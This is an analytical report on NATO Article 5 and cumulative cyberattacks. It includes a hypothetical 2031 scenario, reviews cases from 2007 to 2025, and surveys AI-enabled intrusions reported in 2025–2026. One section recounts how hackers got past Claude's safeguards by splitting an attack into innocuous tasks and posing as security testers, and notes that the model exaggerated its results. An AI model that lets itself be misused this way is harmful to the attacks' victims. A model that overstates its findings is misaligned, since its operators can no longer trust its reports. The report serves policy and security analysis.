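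Clues about the attackers emerge by the evening of 8 December. Apple traces the update to internet addresses in Belarus. British and EU intelligence officers attribute the design of the railway malware to a Chechen hacking group with strong ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Swedish investigators find that saboteurs at a substation broke the link with Denmark, and police arrest three people carrying Russian and Belarusian diplomatic credentials. Ducheine gives no cause for the failure in Stockholm itself.

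In Ducheine's scenario, the Council declares on 9 December that the three attacks came from abroad and fall under Article 5. Three days later it describes them as a single action that entitles the allies to use armed force. It reaches this result by adding together the attacks' effects, the countries that suffered them and the people who carried them out.

### Which parts of the proposal have legal support

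Adding the effects together has the most support. Ducheine writes that case law and legal doctrine already accept the idea. This slightly overstates the support in the three ICJ judgments but fits the Tallinn Manual and the French and Singaporean positions. The effects he describes are harder to add together than he suggests, because much of the damage in the cities was done by rioters who were angry about a fine as well as a failed payment service. The malware caused that damage only indirectly. The deaths on the railway and the expected deaths in Stockholm would contribute far more to the total.

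Combining harms to several allies into one armed attack is new. Ducheine argues that alliances already do this "in a way", because they regard an attack on one member as an attack on all. But Article 5 applies only after an ally has suffered an armed attack. It does not provide for combining lesser harms in Britain, Sweden and Denmark into an armed attack.

The Oil Platforms judgment also points against this step. The United States had mentioned attacks on other countries' ships, but it did not claim to be defending those countries, and the judges considered only whether the United States itself had suffered an armed attack. In 2031, requests for help from every injured ally would remove that obstacle, but they would not establish that attacks on several countries, each below the threshold, can be added together to meet it. The Council might avoid the problem if enough people had died in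 Sweden by 12 December for the attacks there to meet the threshold alone.

Counting different attackers as one is partly new. Existing doctrine covers groups that act in concert, and Ducheine accepts that the attackers must be sufficiently related, for example through a common goal or a coordinated campaign with some unified command. He goes further by treating a loose network of states, hackers and saboteurs as a single attacker, because he thinks it illogical to separate its members. He compares the network to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. If two Pact members had invaded West Germany, he argues, NATO could have used force against any member.

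The comparison is weak because the Warsaw Pact had a treaty, a list of members and a joint command, whereas the allies would have to prove that the network of 2031 existed. The comparison could also lead them to attack the wrong country. *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) explains that a state must direct defensive force at the perpetrator of the armed attack "and no other". If Russia had organised everything and merely routed some traffic through Belarus, the allies could not justify bombing Belarus by saying that both countries belonged to one network. The rules on when a state is responsible for hackers it supports would also matter.

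### Cheap intrusions and shared tools

AI strengthens the case for counting attacks together. A team that once had only enough staff to break into one power company can now use AI agents to target fifty, and can keep the damage at each one small. If lawyers judged every intrusion separately, the team could stay below the threshold for a collective response by spreading the damage across many companies.

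But AI also makes it harder to show that the attacks belong together. Investigators often link intrusions because the attackers used the same malware or followed the same steps. That inference is sound only when few people have the tools, and unconnected attackers can run the same public ones, such as those seen in 2026. Timing can mislead too, since news of a serious software flaw may prompt many groups to exploit it in the same week. The allies would need better evidence of a joint campaign, such as intercepted orders, payments or control servers that only one group could use.

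Ducheine's Council has little of this. The Chechen group designed the railway malware, but someone else could have bought or copied it. Attackers can disguise where their traffic comes from, so the Belarusian addresses prove little about where the phone update came from. The arrests are the strongest evidence, but they concern only the substation. If the Council could not connect the phone and railway attacks to the saboteurs, it would be left with only the power failures, which would probably not be enough to trigger a collective response.

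### The danger of permanent self-defence

McLaughlin would begin a series with the first identifiable wrongful act and end it only when the activity stops. Hostile activity against European allies shows no sign of stopping. Ethik und Militär's *How Russia Could Escalate Its War on Europe* describes a growing number of cyber operations, acts of sabotage and airspace violations, and a shift since mid-2023 towards disrupting infrastructure. Under McLaughlin's rule, an ally could claim a standing right to use force against Russia and choose when to exercise it.

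Brazil's national position warns that abuse of self-defence in cyberspace could lead to "low impact persistent unilateral military action". Such action might escalate. Yoram Dinstein, quoted in the legal journal JUSTICE, observed that states fighting in self-defence often try to destroy the aggressor's armed forces rather than just repel the attack.

Supporters can answer that counting attacks as a series establishes only that an armed attack has occurred. Any force must still be necessary, and O'Meara notes that a state may not need force if repairing a vulnerability would keep the attackers out. In the Nicaragua case, the judges found American measures unnecessary partly because they began months after El Salvador had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. A government that waited a year after the twelfth blackout would have the same problem showing necessity. This answer is good when a campaign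 has ended, but weaker when small attacks continue and another is always likely.

Proportionality sets another limit. McLaughlin would allow only the force needed to prevent the cumulative effects or stop the attacks. In the Armed Activities case, the judges said that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from Uganda's border did not seem proportionate to the rebel raids. But adding attacks together increases the harm against which governments measure their response, and Morello notes that states have used the doctrine to rationalise disproportionate force.

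France and Brazil both regard self-defence as temporary, to be replaced by collective action once the Security Council takes charge. This limit would restrain the allies very little in a conflict with Russia, which can veto the Council's decisions.

A stricter rule would count attacks together only while the allies could show that they belonged to a single continuing operation. Neither France nor Singapore sets a time limit, and attackers could get around a fixed number of weeks by waiting. Ducheine's three emergencies begin on the same day, so they would easily meet the stricter rule. His Council has also registered numerous hybrid incidents over the previous five years. Those incidents might help show what the attackers wanted, but if the allies added their harm to the total, almost any new incident could be enough to justify force.

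## How allies responded to attacks from 2007 to 2025

No ally has invoked Article 5 over a cyberattack, so any estimate of the threshold has to rely on attacks that the allies answered in other ways. Five are especially useful because they disrupted, or nearly disrupted, essential services or large companies in NATO countries. They are the flood of internet traffic against Estonia in 2007, the NotPetya malware of 2017, the attacks on the Viasat satellite network and on Albania's government in 2022, and the sabotage of Polish energy sites in December 2025.

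### Estonia, 2007

In late April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and attackers began flooding Estonian websites with traffic. In these distributed denial-of-service attacks, many hijacked computers send requests to a site until it fails. NATO StratCom COE's *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, lists the president, parliament, police and news outlets among the early targets. A more sophisticated wave began on 4 May and also hit the banks. The attacks peaked on 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory over Nazi Germany, and stopped abruptly ten days later.

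The 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia took down the online services of its two largest banks for about 45 to 90 minutes. CCDCOE's *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)* reports that one of them, Hansabank, lost about $1 million and that the attacks caused no physical damage. NATO StratCom COE estimates the whole country's losses in the "billions of Euro", which is hard to believe because Estonia's entire economy produced only about €16 billion that year.

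Estonia's foreign minister, Urmas Paet, accused Russia on 1 May 2007, four days after the cyberattacks on Estonia began. He said they came from "specific computers and persons in Russian government agencies". Russia denied it, and the computers may have been hijacked. DW's *Probing Cyber Onslaught* (2007) reported on 18 May that the Estonian government had backed away from the accusation and that its defence minister now spoke only of possible Russian involvement. Investigators never found evidence connecting the Kremlin to the attacks, and an Estonian court convicted one student for a minor part in them.

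NATO sent experts to Tallinn, and its secretary general, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, called the attacks a security matter for the alliance. But DW explained that collective defence would not apply, because NATO did not then define cyberattacks as clear military action. In 2014 the allies agreed that a cyberattack could trigger collective defence, but the 2007 attacks would almost certainly not trigger it today, because an hour without online banking is far milder than anything an ally has described as an armed attack in its published position. The main results for the alliance were its first cyber defence policy, approved in January 2008, and the CCDCOE, which opened in Tallinn later that year.

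### NotPetya and Viasat

Ukraine was the main target of the next two attacks, and the allies suffered because the damage spread.

NotPetya began on 27 June 2017 with an infected update to M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their data. The malware copied itself from computer to computer and reached the networks of multinational companies through their branches in Ukraine. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and lost around $300 million. Merck, an American drug maker, lost more than twice as much. Hospitals in Pennsylvania postponed operations. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, and no government has established that anyone died.

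Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the NotPetya attack in June 2017. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia only on 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, and several other allies supported them. The United States imposed sanctions a month later, and the European Union followed in July 2020. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, had reminded reporters the day after the outbreak that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, but no ally is known to have asked to invoke it.

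The allies had at least two legal reasons for caution. First, the harm was almost entirely financial, and even France did not publish its wider view of economic damage until 2019. Second, the attackers had aimed at Ukraine. If Denmark had claimed to be the victim of an armed attack, it would have faced the same objection as the United States did in the Oil Platforms case, that the attack was not aimed at the country making the claim.

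Attackers hit Viasat, an American satellite company, on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. They broke into the system that managed its KA-SAT network and sent commands that overwrote data in customers' modems. Thousands of Ukrainians and tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe lost their internet connections. In Germany and neighbouring countries, the turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of about 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating electricity in automatic mode. Viasat considered the modems repairable but shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was quicker for many customers.

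The EU, Britain, the United States and other governments blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days after the attack. Their sanctions over the invasion were already much heavier than any they had imposed over a cyberattack, so the statements added little pressure. Geography would not have prevented the allies from invoking Article 5, because many of the disabled modems were on the ground in allied countries. But the harm to allies was slight, and their governments were trying to arm Ukraine without entering the war. Claiming that Russia had attacked Germany would have undermined that policy.

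### Albania, 2022

Hackers directly targeted Albania's government in an attack that began on 15 July 2022, disabling government websites and online services and stealing data. Albania shelters the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group, and had expelled several Iranian diplomats in earlier disputes.

Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran on 7 September, 54 days after the attack. In a statement reproduced by the United States Institute of Peace, he said that the attackers had tried to destroy the government's digital infrastructure and paralyse public services but had failed, and that the damage "may be considered minimal compared to the goals of the aggressor". Rama cut diplomatic relations the same day and gave the Iranian embassy's staff 24 hours to leave (Tirana Times, *Albania breaks off diplomatic relations with Iran, blames Tehran for cyberattack*, 2022). This was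 the first known case of a state cutting relations over a cyberattack, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Albania Cuts Diplomatic Ties with Iran over July Cyberattack* (2022).

The allies' joint response was milder. In a statement quoted in AFP's *NATO condemns alleged Iranian cyberattack on Albania* (2022), they expressed solidarity, condemned the attack and promised to help Albania strengthen its cyber defences. Codreanu, in a paper on NATO's cyber policy, calls both the statement and the immediate aid "rather vague". The United States went further on its own, imposing sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and sending teams to help, according to NPR Illinois (2022). The attackers struck Albanian government systems again within days, despite these steps and the break in relations.

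Cyware's *Albania weighed invoking NATO’s Article 5 over Iranian cyberattack* (2022), a brief summary of a Politico article, reports Rama as saying that the attacks were so debilitating that his government considered invoking Article 5. This is hard to reconcile with his September statement. Politicians have reasons to play down an attack to reassure the public and to stress its gravity to get help from allies, so neither account is enough to establish how bad the attacks were. But Albania restored its systems, and a temporary loss of government websites would not meet the scale and effects test under any ally's published position. If Rama had made a formal request, the alliance would probably have refused, and Iran would have seen the refusal.

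### Poland, December 2025

The attacks on Poland on 29 December 2025 came closest to the blackout that allied governments fear. The fullest account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's three national cyber response teams. The attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, during cold weather and snowstorms. They did not ask for a ransom, and CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson.

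The attackers entered the wind and solar farms through firewalls that staff could log into from the internet without a second proof of identity. Many devices inside still had their factory passwords. At the substations that connect the farms to the grid, the attackers loaded corrupted software onto some remote control units, which made the units restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely.

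The power stayed on because these devices relay information and commands but do not generate electricity. Dragos, a security company that worked on the incident, told SecurityWeek that most industrial equipment keeps running in its last known state when it loses contact (*ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*). The attackers may have had enough access to interrupt generation too. But CERT Polska calculates that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day.

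Attackers had been stealing data and passwords from the large heat and power plant for months, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was responsible for the early intrusions. On the morning of 29 December, the attackers sent out a wiper, malware that destroys data. Security software had planted decoy files on the plant's computers, and when the wiper began to alter them, the software stopped it on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a slightly changed version the same day, which also failed.

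The attackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened, and published its findings in August 2026 in *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers had broken into a wind farm and crossed to the plant over the local grid company's private mobile network. They switched the plant's industrial controllers to stop mode and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still inside the network. No customer lost heat or electricity. Staff at first blamed an engineer working for contractors on site, so investigators might have missed this attack if there had been no others that day.

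Dragos told SecurityWeek that nobody could restore certain control devices in the field, and the controller through which the attackers had entered the smaller plant could no longer start. This was lasting physical damage, but to small control devices rather than turbines or transformers.

Officials have described the danger differently. In July 2026 the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* stated that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, but CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million refers to heat customers. A Polish minister said the country had come "very close" to a blackout, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. Prime Minister Donald Tusk, however, said that critical infrastructure, by which he meant the transmission networks, had never been under threat. CERT Polska's technical findings fit Tusk's account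 better. The heat supply was at greater risk than the electricity supply, but the attackers at the larger plant aimed to destroy data, and the heating might have stayed on even if their wiper had succeeded.

On 15 January, 17 days after the attack, Tusk blamed groups "directly linked to the Russian services" at a press conference summarised in the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026). The EU and Britain formally blamed a unit of the Federal Security Service (FSB) only on 13 July, after investigators had disagreed over which Russian service was responsible. They also imposed sanctions on other people and organisations linked to Russian cyber activity. *Cyber / Russia*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), accused the unit of "disruptive sabotage operations" in Poland. The French foreign ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia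 of malicious cyber activities targeting France* notes that the EU was speaking for all 27 member states.

The North Atlantic Council also condemned Russia, in a statement reprinted in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*. The Council called Russia's activities "persistent" and a threat to allied security, and said the allies were ready to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing". The statement did not mention Poland or Article 5. It also did not repeat the 2021 and 2022 wording on cumulative cyber activities, although the EU had just listed nine member states that Russia had targeted over several years. Poland still welcomed both declarations in its government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026), and spoke of using "all available diplomatic tools".

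AI had at most a small part in the attack, not enough to make it AI-enabled. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote much of one script, the wiper used against the manufacturer, including a function that was meant to save time but made the program slower.

### The five attacks compared

None of the governments published a legal explanation for not invoking Article 5, so the last column of the table gives the most likely reasons.

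| Attack and target | Measured harm | Time until a government named the attacker | What allies did together | Why Article 5 was probably not invoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007: government, media and bank websites | Three weeks of disruption; two largest banks' online services down for 45–90 minutes; one bank lost about $1 million | 4 days (Estonia, which then backed away) | NATO sent experts and adopted a cyber defence policy | Slight harm, no proof of who was responsible, and no NATO policy treating cyberattacks as military action |
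| NotPetya, 2017: Ukrainian organisations, then companies worldwide | More than $10 billion in losses | Days (Ukraine); nearly 8 months (Britain and the United States) | Coordinated statements; later, separate US and EU sanctions | Mainly financial harm, which spread from an attack on a country outside NATO |
| Viasat, 2022: satellite internet network | Tens of thousands of customers offline; 5,800 wind turbines without remote monitoring but still running | 75 days (EU, Britain, United States and others) | Coordinated statements | Slight harm to allies, and a wish to stay out of the war in Ukraine |
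| Albania, 2022: government websites and data | Public services interrupted and data stolen; systems later restored | 54 days (Albania and the United States) | NATO statement of solidarity and promise of help | Limited harm; Albania considered Article 5 but chose to cut ties with Iran |
| Poland, 2025: at least 30 wind and solar farms, two heat and power plants, a manufacturer | Remote control lost and some devices ruined; no customer lost heat or power | 17 days (Poland); over 6 months (EU and Britain) | Joint attribution and sanctions by the EU and Britain; NATO statement | The defences held, and the supply of heat and power continued |

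None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone, and the only physical damage known to be beyond repair was to small devices in Poland. A two-hour regional blackout would have disrupted daily life more than the attack on Poland did, and it would still not be an armed attack. The five cases suggest that an attack has to do more harm than these did before the allies will act under Article 5. They don't show how much more, or what the allies would do after a blackout that lasted for days and killed people.

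NotPetya comes closest to testing the threshold because it caused $10 billion in losses, but these were spread across many companies in many countries. Maersk lost $300 million, equal to about 0.1 per cent of Denmark's annual output. The case shows that the allies did not treat large, scattered financial losses as grounds for collective defence. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do if an attack paralysed one member's whole economy.

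In September 2018, seven months after Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya, a journalist asked Estonia's defence minister, Jüri Luik, whether any cyberattack had been an act of war. "I think we haven't risen to that level ― yet," he replied, according to C4ISRNET's *Has a cyber attack constituted an act of war* (2018). Luik was giving a political judgment, and "act of war" is not the treaty's term, but allied ministers have seldom addressed the question so directly in public.

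The kind of target seems to have mattered less than some analysts expected. One analyst cited by NATO StratCom COE thought the 2007 attackers might have provoked a response under Article 5 if they had targeted industrial control systems. In 2025 attackers targeted such systems at more than 30 sites in a member state in the middle of winter, and the allies still responded with statements and sanctions. Governments appear to have judged the attack by the harm it did, as the scale and effects test requires, and given little weight to the harm it could have done.

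Delay also narrowed the allies' choices. Apart from the Estonian accusation, which did not last, and the early statements by Ukraine and Poland, governments took between 54 days and nearly eight months to name the attacker. By then engineers had restored most of the affected systems, and it would have been hard to show that force was still necessary. Governments can still impose sanctions or issue diplomatic statements months after an attack, which helps to explain why they prefer them. Albania's break with Iran was the strongest diplomatic step in any of the five cases, and Albania took it alone.

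Sorin Ducaru, who had by then left NATO, was more optimistic in Defense News' *Cyber ambiguity* (2018). He credited NATO's 2014 declaration with deterring large attacks like the one on Estonia and thought the alliance's remaining problem was small and medium ones. NotPetya does not refute him, because the attackers were targeting Ukraine, which is not a NATO member. But attackers may also have held back for other reasons, or tried to do more damage and failed. Dragos thinks the group that attacked Poland had the skills to do more damage but was in a hurry, which suggests that poor preparation helped limit the harm, whether or not the group also feared NATO.

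### What silence about Article 5 can prove

A government that thought it had suffered an armed attack could still decide not to say so. It might fear a war with Russia, which has nuclear weapons, doubt that every other ally would agree, or not want to draw attention to how badly its defences had failed. From outside, it would look the same as a government whose lawyers had advised that the attack was not an armed attack. State practice shapes the law only when legal belief lies behind it, so the five cases should not be read as rulings that the attacks were not armed attacks.

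The two explanations are hard to separate in Albania's case. Its government considered invoking Article 5 but chose another course, so politics evidently played some part in the decision. But Rama's remarks do not reveal whether his lawyers believed the attack met the legal test or whether he consulted the larger allies.

The allies were probably right on the law in all five cases, given how little physical harm the attacks did. That conclusion rests on the harm and on governments' published positions, and the North Atlantic Council's discussions of the attacks add no support to it. We would learn much more about the threshold if the Council had turned down a request for a collective response and given its reasons, but no ally is publicly known to have made such a request over a cyberattack.

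## AI-enabled attacks reported in 2025 and 2026

AI played hardly any part in the attack on Poland. A month earlier, though, the AI company Anthropic had reported that hackers used its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. In late 2026, several allied governments reported AI-enabled attacks on their own systems within a few weeks of one another. The known harm is stolen data and online services that were down for days. None of these reports describes a death or a wrecked machine.

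### The campaign Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of an attack carried out largely by AI. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

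The hackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that split each attack into small technical tasks. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers told the model they worked for security companies and were testing defences. People chose the targets, and AI agents then surveyed the networks, found weaknesses, exploited them and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. A person had to approve the main steps, such as the break-in and the final removal of data. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model ran for one to four hours and the human operator worked for two to ten minutes.

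Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this figure on the volume and pace of the activity, which peaked at several operations per second, far too fast for someone giving instructions one at a time. The pace is good evidence that the agents worked without step-by-step direction, but weaker evidence for an exact percentage, because the company does not explain how it weighed hours of scanning against a two-minute decision to break in. Anthropic could also see only what the hackers did with Claude. It found signs that they had passed their access to other teams, and if those teams worked by hand, AI's share of the whole operation was smaller.

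Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's account because the company did not name the victims, publish technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own, or explain how it linked the group to the Chinese state. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking groups and methods, describes only a "likely China nexus".

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful, and it argues in the same report that Claude's abilities make it crucial for defence. But some of what it disclosed was unflattering. The hackers got past its safeguards for long enough to launch the campaign, and Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The hackers therefore had to check them, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully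 autonomous attacks.

### The American warning about industrial controllers

The hackers in Anthropic's case wanted information. In August 2026, US agencies warned of activity that could lead to physical harm because it involved programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps in power stations and waterworks.

On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, to survey Siemens controllers in the United States and develop the means to attack them (NSA, 2026). The targets included energy, water, chemical, food and manufacturing sites. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) joined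 the warning, according to *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026).

AI wrote the attack scripts, a substantial part of the work, but people may have planned the campaign and run the scripts themselves. The agencies called the threat active rather than theoretical. TechRadar's *Hackers are using evolved capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that the agencies did not know who was behind it.

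Some accounts of the warning imply that the attackers had already done serious damage. OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an entry in an incident database, states in text written by an AI system that the activity "has already resulted in harm or disruption", whereas the NSA said that disruption could follow. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, is closer to the NSA's description. It describes mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

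Four of the five agencies had warned in April about a different campaign against controllers. EPA's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) attributes it to hackers affiliated with Iran, who were exploiting controllers in several sectors to cause disruption. The advisory's overview does not mention AI. In the AI-enabled case, the agencies had neither a suspect nor an attempt to disrupt services.

### Attack tools that anyone can use

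The hackers in the Anthropic case built their own system, but many attackers in late 2026 used Artex, which they could download. In *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, Constantin (2026) explains that a Chinese engineer released Artex in summer 2026 as a cyber defence tool, and hackers then adapted it. Its AI agents automate steps that used to need a person. Artex has no AI model of its own and relies on outside ones. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies and modified versions still circulate.

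CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names four other tools like Artex: Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. A user describes a goal in words, and the tool's agents turn it into commands and carry them out with little further help (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). The FBI thinks Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once (quoted in Greig, 2026).

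Because the tools are public, finding one in a network reveals little about who put it there. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. Microsoft also observed both kinds of user, including Salt Typhoon, a group linked to China, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that a single China-connected group had used Artex against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries in Europe and telecommunications providers in several regions. CrowdStrike must have had evidence beyond the tool to connect so many targets to one group.

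### Brussels, London and Ottawa

The European Commission, the EU's executive, detected a cyberattack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later. It told the public only on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. The attack disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, defended the delay, saying that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective.

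Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole, and that he knew of no ransom demand. He would not say who was responsible, how large the attack was or whether it had ended (Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026)). He confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but did not name it. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified the tool as Artex (The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026)). If the official was right, the Commission had traces of a particular program, which would be firm evidence of AI use but would not show how much of the work the agents did.

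Britain has published less about its evidence. The attack on 26 November hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution, and they were still down on 1 December. Pension and benefit payments continued. Some affected systems held personal data, but the department had found no evidence that customers' data was lost.

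Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" that the attack was AI-enabled. His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested it. Martin's *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026) notes that the government had not named a suspect or said which agency made the assessment. Burnham also did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or whether AI agents had carried out the attack themselves.

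Speed is a reasonable clue to AI use because AI agents can try many routes into a network at once, but hackers have also used ordinary automated programs to scan networks quickly for decades. Investigators would need traces of a known AI tool, or signs that the software was changing its approach in response to what it found, to tell the two apart. The British government may have such evidence, and the word "nature" may refer to it. On the public record, AI use in this attack is an inference, and AI's share of the work is unknown.

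Canada's foreign ministry learned on 25 November of a breach in the online system that exporters use to apply for permits. The system covers military and strategic goods and handled 5,724 applications in 2025 (ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Got Into Canada’s Military Export Permit System* (2026)). The ministry took it offline and restored all services on 28 November. In Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026), Anita Anand wrote that officials found the breach after detecting wider activity in government networks, and that this activity "appears" to be the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools.

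Anand did not explain what pointed to AI. The Canadian government did not say who was responsible or whether the attackers had stolen anything, according to an Associated Press report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Canada Says Suspected AI-Enabled Cyberattack Hit Government Networks* (2026). It had detected the wider activity over several weeks and warned that it might take some public websites offline while it installed security updates. Canada's cyber security centre has reported in general terms that attackers use AI to link the stages of an attack and repeat them across many targets. ThreatRoundup notes that the centre also said people still choose the targets.

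During the outages in Brussels, London and Ottawa, officials took systems offline to protect them. At least part of the disruption therefore came from the defenders' own decision, which matters when measuring harm. The decision was reasonable, because a department that waits for a full investigation may act too late. Greig cites cases, described by Canadian officials, in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours.

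### The intrusions at American agencies

The United States has reported the most AI-enabled attacks. In its alert of 30 November, CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but it did not blame any country. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were involved. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The FBI did not name an attacker either, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

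American officials gave The New York Times a more specific account, which it published on 4 December. According to IANS's summary, they had become "more confident" that hackers affiliated with China were behind three intrusions involving Artex. The hackers entered the FBI's National Crime Information Center, systems at the Department of Agriculture, and an intelligence analysis system used by the CIA and other spy agencies. Officials thought AI had most likely allowed the hackers to carry out several intrusions in quick succession, but they did not estimate its share of the work.

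The New York Times could not establish how serious the breaches were. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) refers to "sensitive networks", but the intelligence system was unclassified and used to analyse openly available information. SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, provided some of the evidence by giving the newspaper research on a server the hackers appeared to have rented. China's embassy rejected the accusation as disinformation. None of the agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible by the evening of 4 December, so the accusation came from officials speaking to the press and was not a formal attribution by the United States.

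Not every recent American breach should be counted as an AI-enabled attack. Greig reports that the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation and Justice, among others, had disclosed breaches within a few weeks, but does not attribute each of them to AI. Skinner notes that officials blamed most of the widespread outages in November on technical faults. However, incident response companies told Reuters that they had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. That increase is consistent with growth in AI-enabled attacks, but it could have other causes.

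### Known weaknesses, exploited faster

Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) describes a post in which experts at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. They also wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". AI agents use hacking tools that a typical attacker could already obtain, but they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

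The NCSC believes that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly every attack it has seen. It also finds the attacks "noisy", meaning easy to detect, but warns that future tools may be quieter. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, similarly says in remarks quoted by Constantin that attackers who move this fast give up stealth and depth. Stealth matters in attacks on infrastructure because an attacker who wants to cut off a city's power usually has to study the grid company's network for some time without being caught.

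American officials agree with the NCSC that the methods are familiar. CISA's alert states that the tools change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. Amazon may have found an exception. It reported in November that Chinese hackers had used Cairn while breaking into several Asian universities, and had allegedly discovered a previously unknown flaw. Both reports may be correct, because the NCSC was describing the attacks it had seen itself. But if Amazon is right, the NCSC's finding is already too narrow a description of what the tools can do.

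In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent as a result. The rise since September 2026 is consistent with that forecast.

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in June 2026 that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in legacy technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Legacy technology is old equipment and software that the owner still depends on but may be unable to update. Power and water companies have a lot of it because they keep industrial controllers running for decades. In NCSC assessments, "likely" means more probable than not, but well short of certain.

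Horne also said that Britain's critical infrastructure had faced 200 cyberattacks linked to hostile states in the first five months of 2026 (Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*). He did not attribute those attacks to AI, but they suggest that hostile states are already targeting British infrastructure and could use better tools as soon as they have them.

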